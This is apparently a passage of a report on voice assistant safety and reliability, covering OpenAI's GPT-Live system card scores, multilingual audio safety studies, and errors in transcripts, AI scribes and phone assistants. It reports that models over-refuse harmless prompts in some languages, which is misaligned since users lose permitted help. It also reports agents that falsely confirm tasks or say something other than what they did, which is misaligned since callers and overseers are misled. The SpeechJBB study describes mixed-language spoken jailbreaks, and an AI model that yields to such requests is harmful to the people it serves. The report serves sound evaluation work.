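*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that the checks run alongside the conversation. This should keep replies fast, but the user may hear some harmful words before the system reacts. Unlike silence, a spoken safety message can then correct what the user heard. The system card doesn't report how long a check takes, how much harmful speech reaches the user or how often the system interrupts a harmless conversation, so outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI has balanced speed against protection.

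OpenAI adapted the support ChatGPT gives in conversations about self-harm, including the offer of a crisis helpline, for use in voice. Parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT Voice, and OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of suicidal intent.

### OpenAI's two safety tests

The system card compares GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of prompts. One comes from audio that users agreed to share, from which OpenAI removed personal information. OpenAI created the other by generating difficult requests from its safety policies and converting them to speech.

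The card doesn't define its scores. They are probably the share of replies that stayed within OpenAI's rules, because OpenAI defines the main score that way in similar tests of text models.

| | Real audio: Advanced Voice Mode | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
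| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI warns that these scores don't measure how often the models reply safely in ordinary use, because it deliberately chose hard prompts. It built the real-audio test around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had handled imperfectly. This also favors GPT-Live in the comparison, since a different model would probably do better on some of those cases even if it were no safer overall. The score for illicit behavior rose from 0.74 to 0.97, which is probably too large an increase for the choice of cases to explain fully.

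The emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real audio despite that advantage, meaning the share of replies that fell short rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI says neither this drop nor the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini's drop on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95, is statistically significant. But the card doesn't give the number of prompts. If each reply either passed or failed, the emotional reliance drop would normally be significant with about 270 prompts, so the test was probably smaller than that and could easily miss a real decline.

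On synthetic prompts, the emotional reliance score rose instead, from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI notes that these prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model towards unsafe replies. Emotional reliance seems likely to develop in that kind of conversation, so the real-audio result deserves more weight.

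Free users got GPT-Live-1 mini by default. On real audio, it scored 0.84 on mental health and 0.92 on self-harm. Both scores were lower than GPT-Live-1's but higher than those of the smaller version of Advanced Voice Mode that it replaced.

These scores are also out of date, because they predate GPT-Live-1.1. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reports that the newer model did worse on sexual content, mental health, emotional reliance and gore, and that OpenAI plans to investigate the declines. Diario TI calls the declines significant, but adds that the version for developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories. Results for one version therefore may not apply to the other, so a clinic that builds on the developers' version can't rely on ChatGPT's results.

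On December 11, 2026, OpenAI will remove the Advanced and Standard voice options from ChatGPT's settings and move the people who chose them to Live, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT’s Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

### What a transcript leaves out

In the real-audio test, OpenAI transcribed each recording, then generated the model's reply and graded it. The card doesn't specify whether the model received the recording or only the transcript.

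If the model was given the transcript, the test missed whatever the words alone don't convey. A caller who says *estoy bien* ("I'm fine") while crying has the same transcript as one who is fine. The transcript would also omit slurred speech, a long silence or a child's voice. The test would also miss any error the voice model makes when it processes an accent or a change of language directly from audio. If the model was given the recording, the test covers more of this, but a grader working from text could still overlook a cold or mocking tone in the reply.

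The synthetic test used audio input, but synthesised speech doesn't include crying or hesitation unless someone adds them. Neither set of results shows whether the system stopped a harmful sentence in time.

OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to provoke unsafe behavior "across languages", without the live checks. Their tests covered risks specific to sound, such as childlike voices and impersonation. The card reports that later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust, but it doesn't name the languages, give any rates, or include scores for accents or mixed speech.

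### Harmful requests in five languages

OpenAI is not unusual in this. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed developers' published documents for 38 speech models. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation in a stated language, and only three of those evaluations went beyond English.

The researchers then built their own test in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. Fifty-two volunteers from European research institutions recorded harmful or stereotyped statements, and half agreed to let the team publish their recordings. In the spoken condition, the model received the statement as audio and a short question about it as text. In the other conditions, it received the whole request as text, along with audio containing only silence or noise.

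A language model sorted the replies into four groups. "Safe" replies recognised the problem and discouraged it, "unsafe" replies went along with it, and "controversial" replies fell in between. Replies that were "safe by accident" were harmless only because the model being tested had misunderstood the request.

Across the eight models, 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. The share of controversial replies rose less, from 10.3% to 13.0%. The English set contained more requests, so the comparison isn't exact, but nearly every model showed the same pattern.

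The averages combine models with very different rates of unsafe replies. The three commercial models, GPT-Realtime-2 and two versions of Gemini 3.1, gave unsafe replies at most 3.1% of the time. Voxtral, an open model, did so in about a quarter of cases overall and in up to 28% in Spanish and French. For someone choosing an assistant, the model matters more to safety than the language.

Speech was also riskier than text. Models gave unsafe or controversial replies most often when they heard the harmful statement, at rates of 10–44% depending on the model. Most of the open models did worse even when only silence or noise was added to a typed request. Savoldi and colleagues see this as a sign that safety training on text doesn't fully carry over to audio.

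GPT-Realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its replies were safe only because it misunderstood a harmful request. The same kind of mistake could do damage when a user is pleading for help.

The test covers five well-resourced European languages and single requests, none of them entirely spoken. A live conversation in Swahili could go very differently.

### Accents and mixed speech

Savoldi and colleagues also compared native and non-native speakers of English. For five of the eight models, the difference was negligible or not statistically significant. It was largest for GPT-Realtime-2, which gave more accidentally safe replies to non-native speakers, probably because it understood their speech less well. A 2025 study by Roh and colleagues found strong effects of accent, but it used synthetic voices, which may exaggerate or distort accents.

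Mixing languages appears to weaken refusals further. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio models with spoken requests written to get past their safeguards. The models complied more often when a request mixed two languages, especially when neither was English. Some of the models did well on multilingual reasoning tests, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Because the study used clean recordings and deliberate attacks, it can't show how often an ordinary bilingual caller would get a harmful reply.

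Research on text models offers an explanation. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the pattern of internal activity that leads a model to refuse was much the same in every language with safety training. However, models were often worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones outside English. If speech models work the same way, teaching them to recognise harmful requests in Spanish would help more than teaching them more ways to refuse in Spanish.

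### Refusing harmless requests

A model that separates harmful and harmless requests poorly can also refuse harmless ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) measured how often text models refused harmless prompts in South Asian languages. An older version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of the harmless Punjabi prompts, and Qwen and Llama models refused about 22–33% in most languages. Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest.

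Results are better for medical questions, which matter more to the clinic. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial text models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused about 16 of the 3,600 questions (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili and Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused about two and Gemini 3 Flash none. The newer models are very unlikely to refuse a patient who asks about her blood test in Zulu, although the answer could be wrong or the voice model could mishear the question.

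### When a caller needs help

Someone in a crisis needs an assistant to recognise the danger and direct them to a person who can help. A refusal doesn't do that, so refusal tests are weak evidence of how well an assistant handles a crisis. Savoldi and colleagues included requests about suicide and self-harm, but their overall rates combine these with requests about crime, drugs and other subjects.

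Published safety results for ChatGPT as a whole are mixed. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's teen accounts with more than 4,000 prompts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that ChatGPT failed to direct the user to appropriate help in more than 25% of situations where experts thought it should. None of the researchers' conversations on newly created accounts triggered an alert to parents, even after up to an hour on subjects such as suicidal thoughts.

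Both results can be true, because a reply can comply with a company's policy and still not refer a teenager to someone who can help. Neither figure distinguishes between voice and text, or between languages.

A fair test across languages would have native speakers act out the same distress in Spanish, English and a mixture of the two. It would count how often the assistant recognised the danger, replied in a language the caller understood and offered a helpline that answers in that language. An English-only helpline would count as a success in a test of refusals but be little use to someone who speaks only Spanish.

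### Emotional reliance on voice

In 2024, OpenAI said people might become attached to its voice mode. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* quotes its warning that users might form social relationships with the AI and need less human contact. OpenAI thought this could benefit lonely people but might harm healthy relationships.

People did become attached to GPT-4o, though not necessarily to its voice. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from a campaign to keep it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. People who join the campaign are far more attached than the average user, so the figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT users in general.

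The GPT-Live card includes an emotional reliance score. In its tests of text models, OpenAI defines this score as whether the model avoids replies that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. A model could therefore score 1.00 even if some users came to depend on it because they enjoy talking to it every evening.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that training can change this score quickly. Between August and October 2025, the score for ChatGPT's default text model rose from 0.507 to 0.976. GPT-Live-1 scored lower, at 0.82, but on different prompts, which were chosen because an older voice model had handled them badly.

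Measuring emotional reliance itself requires evidence from users. OpenAI distinguishes tests on difficult prepared conversations from measurements in live use, which can show how common a problem is. When it launched GPT-Live, OpenAI said it was starting to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term, building on its earlier research into emotional use of ChatGPT. The system card has no figures from live use.

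OpenAI designed the new voice mode for longer conversations, though it says it isn't trying to create an AI companion. tportal reports that the head of ChatGPT Voice talks to it for 30 to 40 minutes on walks. In OpenAI's comparisons, people preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode about three-quarters of the time, but those conversations lasted only 5 to 10 minutes. That is long enough to judge whether a voice is pleasant, but dependence would take weeks or months to appear. To find out whether voice increases dependence, researchers could randomly assign people to speak or type to the same model for several months, then compare how much they use it, how lonely they feel and how often they see other people.

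## Which failures matter most when millions of people use voice assistants?

Wrong names, numbers and dates probably do the most harm overall, because voice assistants often get them wrong and callers can't see what the assistant recorded. A false confirmation is rarer but worse for the person who hears it. An awkward accent is the easiest failure to notice and usually the least harmful.

### How a rare error becomes a daily event

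In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. That number will probably grow. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*, OpenAI gave the new voice models to free users because they had become cheap enough to run.

Some phone services are also very large. Voice AI answers about half of T-Mobile's customer-service calls, and the company's AI handles more than 200,000 conversations a day, according to Shibu's *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* (2026). The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, used automation to handle almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to an audit by its Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

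The table shows what would happen if one request in 10,000 went wrong. That error rate, the clinic's 100 calls a day, and the one spoken request a week for each ChatGPT user are all invented.

| Service | Requests a day | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21.4 million | 2,140 a day |
| T-Mobile | 200,000 | 20 a day |
| Social Security | 95,000 | About 10 a day |
| One clinic | 100 | One every 100 days |

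A failure rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent. In the simulated bank calls described earlier, researchers found that what the agent said clearly didn't match what it did about once in every 120 calls.

The clinic would see this error only a few times a year and could easily dismiss each case as a fluke. A supplier that serves hundreds of clinics would have enough cases to see a pattern, but only if the clinics reported them.

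### Ranking the failures

The total harm from an error depends on three things:

expected harm = how often it happens × how much damage it does × chance that nobody notices in time

Nobody has measured all three for every kind of error, so this ranking is a rough judgement:

| Failure | How often | Damage | Who could notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, number or date | Often | From a wasted trip to the wrong drug | The caller, if the assistant reads the detail back |
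| False confirmation | Seldom | A missed appointment or an unpaid bill | Almost nobody, because the caller thinks the task is done |
| Invented phrase in a transcript | Seldom in clear speech, often in silence or noise | Usually none, occasionally a false medical record | Someone who checks the text against the recording |
| Awkward accent | Often in some languages | Usually small | The caller, at once |

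A false confirmation can hide a failed booking until the patient arrives for the appointment. Healthwatch's *AI in NHS care* (2026) quotes a patient who made several attempts to book through a surgery's AI system, then went to the appointment and found "Not a trace" of it. The account doesn't make clear whether the patient spoke or typed to the system, or what went wrong inside it.

Errors like this are harder to catch in spoken messages because the listener can't reread them. If an assistant writes "Cancelled: Thursday, 9:30", the patient can look at the message again that evening and spot the mistake. The clinic's caller hears *cancelé la del jueves* ("I cancelled Thursday's") only once, and if she was expecting *martes* ("Tuesday"), she may not notice the error.

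The clinic's staff, by contrast, can reread a transcript as often as they like. But an invented phrase looks the same on the page as a real one, so someone has to listen to the recording to find it.

### Names, numbers and dates

*τ-Elicitation* (2026) tested how well voice agents collect exact details from simulated callers. The table shows how often the agents got the same detail right in all three attempts.

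| Detail | Right three times out of three |
|---|---|
| Dates | 60.0% |
| Phone numbers | 46.7% |
| People's names | 30% |
| Addresses | 10% |
| Made-up names | 3.3% |
| Medications | 1.7% |

Dates and phone numbers are easier because they follow a fixed format. The agents had no list of medications to choose from, so a pharmacy that gave its assistant such a list would probably get better results. Requiring three out of three is also a strict standard.

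Reviewers examined 90 failed calls and blamed the agent for 81. They attributed 42 of those to mishearing, 16 to faulty logic, six to misjudging when the caller was speaking, and only two to inventing information. They couldn't agree on a cause for the other 15. Better reasoning would therefore fix only a minority of these errors.

Small error rates add up when a task needs several details. If an assistant gets each detail right 90% of the time and needs four of them, it gets all four right only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

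Mishearing a detail can also stop a call at the identity check. In Bogavelli and colleagues' tests, eight systems verified the caller's identity in 60–89% of conversations. Callers know when this check fails, but a misheard phone number is harder to notice because they find out only when the clinic doesn't ring back.

### Text that nobody spoke

Some speech recognisers produce whole sentences that nobody said. In the best-known study, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through OpenAI's Whisper. The clips came from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that strokes often cause. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. That is roughly one harmful invention in every 260 transcripts. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused for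 longer.

That study is now dated, but Whisper still invents text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports that people download Whisper's large version about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival. In his tests, it wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of background noise from an empty room, and for 97% of music clips. These rates are far above 1% because the clips contain no speech. A phone call is mostly speech, but it also has pauses, traffic noise and hold music.

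As with mixed languages, the text Whisper has already written can influence its next words more than the audio does. When the audio contains little or no speech, Whisper tends to write fluent text anyway.

Making a recogniser less likely to write words during silence can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained on Malay speech and on recordings without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases in the audio, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, so a caller's "no, no, no" might be missing from the transcript.

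Zolkepli tried to fix this by training Whisper on both silence and genuine examples of the phrases it tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". His best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the real phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, which were chosen because they had already made a recogniser fail.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, reduced invented text without retraining Whisper. They identified internal activity that accompanies invented text and removed it whenever Whisper's output suggested that nobody was speaking. Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, the share of clips with invented text fell from 31.3% to 3.7%. The method also made Whisper reject between 0.4% and 10% of clips of people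 reading English aloud, depending on the model and the test. They suggest keeping uncertain clips and flagging them for a person to check.

Newer systems seem to do better. OpenAI claims that its December 2025 transcription model invents 89% less text than its original Whisper service, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. If the same reduction applied to the 2024 recordings, about one transcript in 900 would still contain invented text.

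Models that process audio directly can also report speech that isn't there. *MECAT* (2025) shows several models' descriptions of two clips without speech. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-Omni described someone saying "I'm gonna be a daddy", while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly found no speech in either clip. Two clips are too few to estimate how often this error happens.

### From a wrong transcript to a wrong medical record

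The clearest evidence of harm comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes. Like voice assistants, they have to turn speech into an accurate record.

Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province chose 20 approved scribes. Each supplier had processed the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals had checked the notes:

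- 9 of the 20 scribes invented information or treatment steps, such as a referral for therapy.
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one consultation.

Ontario approved the scribes anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score and having a presence in the province counted for 30%, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

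Some errors are so strange that a doctor would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug *pantoprazole* into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). Replacing one heart drug with another would be more dangerous, because the note would still make sense.

A low error rate per sentence can also obscure how many notes contain a serious error. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They judged 1.47% of the sentences to be invented, and 44% of those to be serious enough to affect a diagnosis or treatment. At these rates, a 40-sentence note would contain 0.6 invented sentences on average, and about one note in four would contain a serious one if the serious ones were spread evenly across notes.

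Staff find many of these errors. In a hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content at least once, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings. This figure doesn't measure how many notes contained invented content.

Social workers face the same problem. Social Work Today reports that one told researchers a transcription tool had recorded suicidal thoughts the client never mentioned. The usual safeguard is to have a worker approve each document. But CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that gives legal advice on social care, notes that some staff spend an hour checking while others skim in minutes. Ontario's auditor recommends making doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note. That would record who approved it, but a rushed doctor could still confirm a note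 without reading it.

### Who gets the errors?

People with strong accents, speech difficulties or less widely supported languages get more than their share of the failures. *AfriSwitch* found average error rates of at least 36% on mixed-language African speech. In Zolkepli's results, Whisper's word error rate was 3.5% on English audiobooks but 31.8% on everyday Malaysian speech, in which people often move between Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. As in the African tests, the type of recording may explain part of the gap.

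Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) describes the experiences of patients in northern England with AI receptionists at family doctors' surgeries. The best known, Emma, asks why the patient is calling and passes the answer to staff. The most common complaint was that it couldn't understand a Yorkshire accent. One patient called four times without getting her answers across.

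When Emma can't understand a word, it may ask the patient to spell it, sometimes using code words such as "M for Mike". This protects patients from getting the wrong drug, but few people can spell their medication. The extra work falls mostly on people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English. *τ-Elicitation* similarly found that realistic caller behaviour in simulated calls led to more corrections but didn't measurably change how often agents got a detail right. Two groups can therefore have the same success rate even though one has to work much harder.

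Some patients can't make a voice assistant understand them even with extra effort. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that a surgery in South Yorkshire withdrew its AI receptionist after a woman recovering from a stroke couldn't make it understand her and moved to another practice.

An accent can also be a sign of a more serious failure. For months, callers who chose Spanish on a Washington state driver-licensing line heard English in a strong Spanish accent, with only the numbers in Spanish. One announcement gave the wait as "less than 'tres' minutes". Attanasio (2026) reports in *Washington roasted for using AI feature with heavily accented English* that a resident noticed the problem in the summer of 2025, found it still there in February 2026 and posted a video that drew about 2 million views. The agency apologised only after that, and blamed a mistake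 by its staff. A caller who speaks English might laugh, as the resident did, but someone who speaks only Spanish would get no help.

The first remedy also had a drawback, because the agency removed the foreign-language options from its phone system, according to StateScoop's *Washington state agency removes AI with Spanish-accented English from phone system*.

Buyers seldom test for unequal treatment. Ontario asked suppliers of scribes to describe how they prevent bias but didn't ask for test results. One way to test an assistant is to keep the words the same and change only the voice. *Hear Me Out* (Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely, 2025) presents a tool that lets a user ask a question, ask it again in an altered voice and compare the two replies. Measuring how often the treatment differs would require repeating this with many questions and voices.

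### Reading back, showing and handing over

The simplest protection against a wrong detail is to check it immediately. In *τ-Elicitation*, agents completed 82% of multi-detail tasks when each detail was checked and tried again after an error, up from 64%. A real clinic can check a date of birth against its records, but it can check a new phone number only by reading it back to the caller.

The assistant should read back the details before it acts, because afterwards it may be too late to correct a mistake. A good question for the clinic's caller would be *¿Cancelo la del martes y dejo la del jueves?* ("Shall I cancel Tuesday's and keep Thursday's?"). She can catch a mistake more easily when the question names both days than when the assistant only asks "Is that right?"

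If reading details back to callers added six seconds to each of Social Security's 2.9 million automated calls, callers would spend about 4,800 more hours a month on the phone. It therefore makes sense to read back only the details that would do harm if they were wrong.

The read-back can also be wrong. Bogavelli and colleagues found that voice agents sometimes drop a character from a code, add one, or substitute a similar-sounding one. An assistant could record a phone number correctly, misread it aloud, and then replace the correct number with a wrong one when the caller objects.

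Reading back the request also doesn't prove that the assistant carried it out. A text message can prove this if the appointment system sends it after the calendar has changed. The caller can reread the message, and if it doesn't arrive, they know something may have gone wrong. If the voice model writes the message itself, it may repeat a false confirmation.

ChatGPT can show cards on screen during a spoken conversation, for subjects such as weather, stocks and sports, but these don't help someone on a landline. Healthwatch Doncaster found that some patients have neither a smartphone nor internet access at home, and that Emma may deal with a call by sending a link. Suppliers told Healthwatch that if a caller explains that they have neither, the system doesn't automatically transfer the call to a person, although a surgery can set it up to do so.

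A person can handle problems that the assistant can't, but only if callers can reach a person. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes how John McGing called Social Security in 2025 to ask how to prevent overpayments to his son. A chatbot gave him stock answers to other questions and ignored his key presses. He reached an employee only after the chatbot malfunctioned. Former officials said the previous administration had tested the technology and judged it wasn't ready.

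Handing calls to a person is expensive because it takes staff to answer them. If one in ten of Social Security's automated calls went to a person, its employees would have 290,000 more calls a month. One surgery in Healthwatch Doncaster's report started using Emma because it couldn't recruit or keep receptionists. It later switched Emma off and still has the staffing problem. Another surgery told its patients that its system cost more than a receptionist.

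A cheaper option is to transfer only the callers most likely to need a person. Surgeries can keep a list of phone numbers that bypass Emma, and practice managers consider it one of their most valuable tools. But almost no patients know about the list, and some surgeries accept requests to join only by email or online form. Emma can also speak other languages, which could help patients who now depend on a relative to call for them. At one surgery, nobody knew whether anyone had ever used this feature.

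These services can work well. Many patients, especially younger ones, preferred Emma to waiting in a queue. Of the four surgeries that Healthwatch Doncaster describes in most detail, two still use an AI receptionist and two have stopped. Healthwatch Doncaster found that success depended largely on having someone read the output, report mistakes and check the corrections, which it considers close to a full-time job.

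### Failures that don't reach the statistics

A service can miss failures that its callers notice immediately. One patient in severe pain called her surgery because the app had offered her an appointment a week away. The voice assistant, Emma, kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her, then told her to go to the emergency department. She hung up in tears, but the call was counted as answered in the surgery's figures. Patients who change surgeries because of the system are also missing from the complaints figures.

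Social Security has a similar gap in its data. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their problem on the first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation couldn't take it. Feedback on automation comes through a general form on the agency's website.

The agency's average waiting time was also easy to misread, even though the auditors found that its figures were calculated correctly. The official figure for September 2025 was about 7 minutes, but the agency counted callbacks as no wait. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback waited about 62 minutes.

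An average error rate can hide a model's failure on an entire language. Another Malay version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested matched OpenAI's large-v3 version on English audiobooks, with a 3.5% word error rate. But on the typical language in a test of 58, it made more character errors than there were characters to transcribe, which a developer who checked only the English score would have missed.

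### How many mixed-language calls does a test need?

Suppose the clinic tests its assistant on 1,500 calls, and 2% of them, or 30 calls, mix Spanish and English. If the assistant handles all 30 correctly, the clinic might conclude that mixed speech is not a problem.

But an assistant that fails 10% of mixed calls would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time:

chance of no failures = (1 − failure rate)³⁰ = 0.9³⁰ = 0.042

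Thirty calls without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of calls gives a quick estimate of this limit, in this case 3/30, or 10%.

Failures on mixed calls barely change the overall score. If the assistant failed 10% of its mixed calls, the failure rate across all 1,500 calls would rise by only 0.2 percentage points. If it failed every mixed call but handled all the others correctly, it would still score 98%.

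The next table shows how many mixed-language calls the assistant would have to handle without failure to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence.

| To rule out a failure rate above | Mixed calls needed | Ordinary calls needed to find that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

The clinic can avoid most of this work by recruiting bilingual callers instead of waiting for mixed calls. Testing 299 mixed calls is manageable, but sorting through nearly 15,000 ordinary calls to find them probably isn't. The calls should come from many different people, because 299 calls from one speaker would mostly test how well the assistant understands that speaker. The clinic should also report the result separately, because combining these calls with the other 1,500 would hide it in the average again.
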